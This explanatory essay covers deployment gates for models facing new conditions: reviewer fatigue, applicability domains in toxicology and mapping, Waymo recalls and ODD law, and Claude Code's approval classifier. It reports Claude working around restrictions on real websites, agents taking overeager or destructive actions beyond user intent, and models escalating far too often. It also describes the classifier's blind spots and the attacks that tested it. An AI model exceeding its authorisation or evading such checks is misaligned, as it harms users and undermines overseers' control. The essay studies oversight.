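The cost rule also assumes that every review costs the same and works equally well, but the gate can change both. If the 590 alarms in the earlier example came in a single day and each took five minutes to review, reviewing them would take 49 hours, more than six people could do in an eight-hour day. With the failure rates in the first row of the table, only about 20 of the 590 episodes would end in failure. A reviewer would find nothing wrong in about 29 cases out of 30, and could easily start to approve requests without reading them.

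Suppose tired reviewers catch only half of the agent's failures. A review then prevents an average loss of $0.5 \times p \times 1{,}000$, which exceeds its cost of 5 only if $p$ is above 1%. By the cost rule, the company should double the threshold and let the agent do more alone, even though supervision has become worse. The company can avoid this by giving each reviewer fewer requests, and it can measure how many failures reviewers catch by adding some requests it knows to be wrong.

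Reviewer fatigue is particularly dangerous for a competence-aware system. A reviewer who approves everything gives the consistent answers that the convergence theorem requires. The agent would learn that approval is certain and propose higher levels of autonomy, which the same reviewer would also approve.

An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by escalating too often. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests, Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B had estimated thresholds above 100%, meaning they would have escalated more than half the time even with perfect accuracy. Telling a model how much worse an error is than an escalation can help. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice in 62% of cases originally and in 79% when it was told that an error was four times as bad as an escalation and had time to reason. Neither change helped much without the other.

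A company can also cap the number of requests it reviews, but then it has to choose which ones. It should rank them by expected loss rather than by novelty. An unfamiliar request to read a file, with a 3% chance of a failure that causes a loss of 10, has an expected loss of 0.3. A familiar-looking request to delete a database, with a 1% chance of a failure that causes a loss of 1,000, has an expected loss of 10 and should be reviewed first.

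## Gates that are in use

Regulators, robotaxi companies and makers of software agents already have to decide when to rely on a model in conditions that are new to it. The clearest examples of gates that use a novelty measure come from toxicology and environmental mapping, where models make predictions but don't act on them.

### Models that refuse to predict

Toxicologists use statistical models to predict how poisonous a chemical is from its structure, and these predictions can replace some animal tests. In 2004 OECD member countries agreed on five principles for validating these models. The third requires a defined domain of applicability, meaning the range of chemicals for which the model's predictions are reliable. REACH, the EU's chemicals law, lets a company submit a prediction instead of a test result only if the chemical falls within the model's domain and other conditions are met,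 such as adequate documentation.

The OECD principle doesn't prescribe a way to measure the domain. For linear models, a common choice is leverage:

$$h = x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x$$

Here $X$ is a table with one row of descriptors for each training chemical, such as its weight and its solubility, and $x$ is the row for the new chemical. Each row also contains a 1 for the model's constant. The leverages of the training chemicals average $p/n$, where $p$ is the number of columns and $n$ the number of chemicals, and the usual limit is three times that average. A model with four descriptors and 100 training chemicals has an average leverage of 5/100 = 0.05 and a limit of 0.15. If a new chemical has a leverage of 0.4, the company needs a different model or a laboratory test.

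Leverage is a rescaled Mahalanobis distance from the average training chemical, so it also misses anything the descriptors don't record. A molecule with an unrecorded reactive group can fall well within the domain and still be far more toxic than the model predicts.

*Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2021) develops a similar gate for maps. Ecologists often measure a variable such as soil carbon at a few hundred sites, then train a model to predict it everywhere else from climate, elevation and satellite data. The model will predict a value for a desert even if none of the samples came from one. Meyer and Pebesma calculate an area of applicability and recommend limiting the map's predictions to it.

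Their method first puts all the predictors on the same scale and multiplies each by its importance in the model. It then calculates a dissimilarity index for every location:

$$DI = \frac{d_{\min}}{\bar{d}}$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the distance to the most similar training site and $\bar{d}$ is the average distance between training sites. These are distances between predictor values, not kilometres on the ground. If $\bar{d}$ is 4, a valley at a distance of 1 from its most similar site has an index of 0.25, and a desert at a distance of 3 has an index of 0.75.

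The threshold comes from cross-validation, in which researchers divide the training sites into groups and predict each group with a model trained on the others. The method calculates every training site's index relative to the sites in the other groups, removes outliers, and takes the highest remaining value. If that value is 0.33, the valley is inside the area of applicability and the desert is outside it.

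Cross-validation has measured the model's error at distances up to this threshold but not beyond it. In simulations with known true values, Meyer and Pebesma found that the cross-validation error was comparable to the error inside the area but was no guide to the error outside it. Weighting the predictors by importance keeps irrelevant differences from counting as novelty, as they do in many image detectors. The method still assumes that the same predictor values lead to the same outcome everywhere. If farmers drained one of two otherwise identical valleys a century ago, the index won't reflect the difference unless drainage is among the predictors.

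### How Waymo approves a new city

A robotaxi that meets something unfamiliar is already in traffic and has to act, so Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, makes its main decisions before it launches a new release or opens in a new city.

In November 2025 Waymo began driving without anyone at the wheel in Miami and announced that Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando would follow within weeks. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* explains that the company compares its driving performance in each new city with a "proven baseline" and identifies any unique local characteristics. It refines the software if necessary, though Waymo says that fewer changes are needed with every city. The post doesn't specify the performance measures or how large a difference would delay a launch.

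Waymo compares how well the car drives, so the result is more like an adaptation gap than a novelty score. A city with unusual streets would pass if the car drove there as well as elsewhere. But the comparison covers only what happens during the test drives. If Waymo tested a city only in its dry season, it would learn little about how the car handles floods there.

A formal review follows. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies the same analysis to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicle platforms. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out the twelve criteria that Waymo uses. Most concern the car's expected performance or the completeness of the safety work. For instance, Waymo compares the predicted number of collisions per million miles with a benchmark for human drivers, and checks that engineers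 have verified each safety requirement. Three criteria involve novelty:

| Criterion | What may be new | How Waymo uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 9. High severity assessment | Scenarios with a high potential for injury | The rate of new discoveries indicates how many may still be unknown |
| 10. Conservative severity estimates | Bugs found on the road or in simulation | Novelty helps to determine who handles a bug, along with its cause and worst plausible harm |
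| 12. Field safety | Sources of risk in the operating fleet | A new risk can lead Waymo to suspend part or all of the service |

The ninth criterion resembles an estimate of the missing mass, but the company judges it qualitatively, and a low discovery rate in Phoenix is weak evidence about Miami. None of the twelve criteria measures how much a new city differs from the old ones.

People make the final decision. Each criterion has an owner, who reports on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and recommends a decision, and Waymo's Safety Board approves both the targets and the release. Favarò and colleagues, who all worked at Waymo, write that no criterion has formal priority and that the company combines them qualitatively, but single events have blocked a deployment or restricted an active one. The paper gives no numerical targets, on the grounds that industry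 and regulators first need to agree on the right metrics. Outsiders therefore can't check how strict the gate is.

The Safety Board can also approve a release with limits. It decides which conditions to include in the operational design domain (ODD), how quickly to introduce the software, how many miles the fleet may drive, and how to divide those miles between cities. Favarò and colleagues give the example of two cities where the same range of rainfall is within the ODD. The risk differs if one city gets much more of that rain.

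A mileage limit is useful even if nobody can measure how new a city is. Suppose Waymo believes the car will have between one and five serious failures per million miles in a new city, but can't narrow the range. With a limit of 100,000 miles, Waymo should expect at most half a serious failure before it reviews the results.

### Failures after approval

On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo cars stopped in the road, some blocking traffic, and the company suspended its service. According to Waymo, its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote staff, and so many requests came at once that the answers were delayed.

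Each dark junction was a familiar situation, so a detector that scored one scene at a time would probably not have raised an alarm. But there were more of them than usual. Suppose 500 cars each request help once an hour and each request takes a minute. About eight people can handle that. If each car requests help every five minutes, the company needs 100 people. Any gate that sends uncertain cases to a person can fail this way, because a single event may make every agent uncertain at once.

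Waymo's sixth criterion covers improper stops and stranded cars, but it compares their rates with targets. A hundred cars stuck on one evening, when they might block an ambulance, produce the same average rate as a hundred cars stuck on a hundred different days.

In other cases, the car detected the problem but responded badly. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes an empty car that came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The car detected that the water might be impassable, but it only slowed down and drove on. That day Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from fast roads at risk of flooding. Four days later the Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. A novelty detector would have added little, since the car had already detected the hazard.

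A December 2025 recall involved school buses, which are common on American roads. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars sometimes stopped or began to stop for a bus, then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

Closed freeway lanes have caused the most trouble. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in which Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company introduced countermeasures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other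 hazards, or both.

The committee restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June the Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. Waymo updated the software and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. But Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo changed its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three more cars entered closed lanes within days.

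California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). In one of the incidents behind the ban, a Waymo car tried to pass police officers who were running a traffic break, which slows all the traffic on a freeway. The order covers only California, but Waymo stopped freeway driving in all its markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will remain until Waymo corrects the problems.

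Later that month Waymo issued two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) is only partly right to attribute such problems to unexpected situations that the cars have no script to handle. Construction zones are a predictable driving condition, but they can involve many arrangements of signs, cones and police cars, and the June update evidently didn't prepare the cars for all of them. Waymo's gate had approved a return to freeways based on a fix for a category that was too broad.

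It is hard to judge from these incidents how well the release process works. Waymo's recall reports don't include the number of closures its cars handled correctly, so outsiders can't convert the eleven autumn incidents into a failure rate. Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 11 times fewer serious-injury collisions than human drivers doesn't settle the question, because a car can have a low average crash rate and still fail repeatedly in one kind of situation, particularly if most of those failures don't end in a crash.

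### What the law requires of an operational design domain

European and UN rules require an automated car to detect the limits of its ODD. Under the EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, the manufacturer sets the conditions of the ODD. The car must detect when those conditions no longer hold, anticipate leaving the ODD, and stop safely at the boundary. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which a person remains available to drive. If the system can no longer operate within its conditions, it must prompt the driver to take over and stop the car safely if the driver doesn't respond.

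US federal safety standards don't require the government to approve an ODD before a car goes on the road. The regulator's voluntary 2017 guidance recommends that developers define and document one. The federal government mainly acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls.

California does require a permit. Under its 2018 rules, a manufacturer must describe the ODD in its application and certify that the car cannot drive itself outside the ODD. The manufacturer must also identify common conditions in which the car can't operate reliably. The rules list examples, including snow, fog and construction zones.

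All these rules treat the ODD as a list of conditions, and none sets a threshold for a novelty score. A list is easier to enforce than a score because a car can often check directly whether it is on a freeway or in heavy rain. But a list doesn't catch situations that are inside the ODD but outside the model's competence, a gap that Hodge and colleagues describe. For example, an unusual pattern of cones in a construction zone within the ODD doesn't by itself trigger a safe stop. Waymo's response to the flood and California's freeway ban both narrowed the permitted domain to deal with this gap, but only after cars had failed.

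### How users decide for a coding agent

The user or employer usually decides how much a coding agent may do, because no public authority issues permits for such agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

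Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to new users checking each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Stepping in afterwards works if the agent writes a bad function, which the user can reject, but not if it deletes a database.

This gate depends on the user's experience with the agent rather than on the environment. Anthropic grouped the sessions by account age, not by project. Someone who has used the agent on small websites for a year may therefore leave auto-approval on when they first open a payment system, even though the good record comes from a different environment.

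Oversight also declined as tasks became more complex, even though complex tasks probably give an agent more chances to go wrong. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical in long tasks and that experienced users may take on more of the complex work.

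The agent partly makes up for this by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to gather diagnostic information (21%), to request missing credentials or access (12%), and to get approval before an action (11%). An unfamiliar environment was not among the five most common reasons, though it could have caused some of the stops to gather diagnostic information. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

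Only 0.8% of tool calls in the customer data appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 of the 998,481 calls in the sample. Claude classified the calls and couldn't see each customer's whole system, so an action that looked reversible may not have been.

### A gate that judges the action

Anthropic built auto mode to reduce reviewer fatigue. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company reports that users accepted 93% of approval requests. Auto mode hands most of these decisions to a second model, the classifier. An action passes through up to four steps:

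1. Actions on a fixed list of safe tools, such as reading or searching files, go ahead, as do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review them in the version history.
3. A fast classifier checks everything else, including shell commands and changes to files outside the project. It gives a one-word answer and errs towards blocking.
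4. If it flags an action, the classifier checks the action again, this time with written reasoning, and makes the final decision.

The classifier's decision depends on what an action would do, whether the user authorised it, and whether it crosses a trust boundary. By default, the boundary contains only the code repository the agent is working in, but the user can add other systems. More than twenty rules cover actions to block, such as mass deletion, turning off logs, or releasing software to live servers.

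None of this measures how new the environment is. The classifier would block the mass deletion of cloud storage on a server the agent had worked on for years, and would allow a file search on one it had never seen. That is an advantage for many of the failures described earlier. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code, and the agent prepared to delete them from the shared server. Auto mode should block this because the request is vague and the deletion is irreversible. For the same reasons, it should stop an agent about to delete old logs at a company that archives them.

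But the classifier can misjudge a consequence that depends on the environment. It reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions, because Anthropic removed command output to prevent hostile text in a file or web page from influencing the decision. For example, if a synchronisation service copies deletions to forty laptops and only the command output mentions this, the classifier can't take the copying into account. Anthropic lists a similar problem among the threats, in which an agent believes that a resource belongs to a test when other people are also using it.

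Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The table gives the error rates.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check prevents most unnecessary interruptions but lets more of the dangerous actions through. The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up proposed code changes as permission to overwrite their history.

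Auto mode also has a gate based on the agent's recent record. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent must stop and a person takes over. In an unfamiliar environment, an agent whose usual methods fail may try riskier ones and reach this limit sooner. But the limit counts only blocked actions, so it doesn't protect against mistakes the classifier permits.

### Comparing auto mode with human approval

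Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would use auto mode from 14 August 2026, unless the user had chosen another default. Auto mode remained optional for Enterprise customers at that point. Anthropic justified the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%.

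Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is strong evidence of reviewer fatigue, though the exact figures may not apply to a company's own engineers. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and none of their own systems were at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual.

At a catch rate of 13.6%, human review is rarely worthwhile. In the earlier example, where a review costs 5 and a failure costs 1,000, review would be worthwhile only if the agent's chance of failure was above about 3.7%, compared with 0.5% if review caught every failure.

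Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users chose the mode themselves, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Some of Anthropic's later changes gave the classifier information about the environment. It now receives the current state of the repository before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, and it checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the agent uploads code. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked the system before and after Anthropic added more context of this kind, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were artificial and deliberately malicious, so neither rate applies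 to ordinary use. But the improvement suggests that specific facts about an environment can help a gate even if nobody measures how new the environment is. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Taking away access

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

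This gate requires no estimate of how new a website is or how likely the agent is to fail there. It works even if the agent or its developers have misunderstood the environment, as long as the access is actually off. The drawback is that an agent that customers will use on the live web must now be tested on copies of websites, so good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave after deployment.

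International guidance also calls for evidence before deployment. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents names "validated deployment" as one of ten principles for managing their risks, along with least privilege, interruptibility and human oversight. Bengio and colleagues note that the practices and evidence behind the principles vary considerably in maturity. Their research priorities include benchmarks that close the gap between reliability in evaluations and in the real world.

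### What each gate depends on

| Gate | What decides | Uses a novelty measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity models under REACH | Whether a chemical falls within the model's domain | Yes, if the domain is a measured distance |
| Area of applicability for maps | Dissimilarity index and a threshold from cross-validation | Yes |
| Waymo's release review | Predicted performance and the Safety Board's judgment | Only as one consideration among many |
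| Legal rules on the ODD | A written list of conditions | No |
| California's freeway ban | The car's track record | No |
| Auto-approval in Claude Code | The user's judgment | No |
| Auto mode | The action's risk, the user's consent and a trust boundary | No |
| Anthropic's internet suspension | Permissions, restricted after incidents | No |

Toxicology and mapping have three advantages over robotaxis and software agents. Their models take a short, fixed list of inputs, which makes distance easier to define. The models also don't change the thing they are predicting. Finally, refusing to predict causes relatively few problems, since a laboratory can test the chemical and a mapmaker can leave the area blank. But an agent that stops halfway through a database upgrade may leave the company with a system that works in neither its old version nor its new one.

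An agent is in a similar position to those models only before it starts work, when a company can still refuse without leaving anything half finished.
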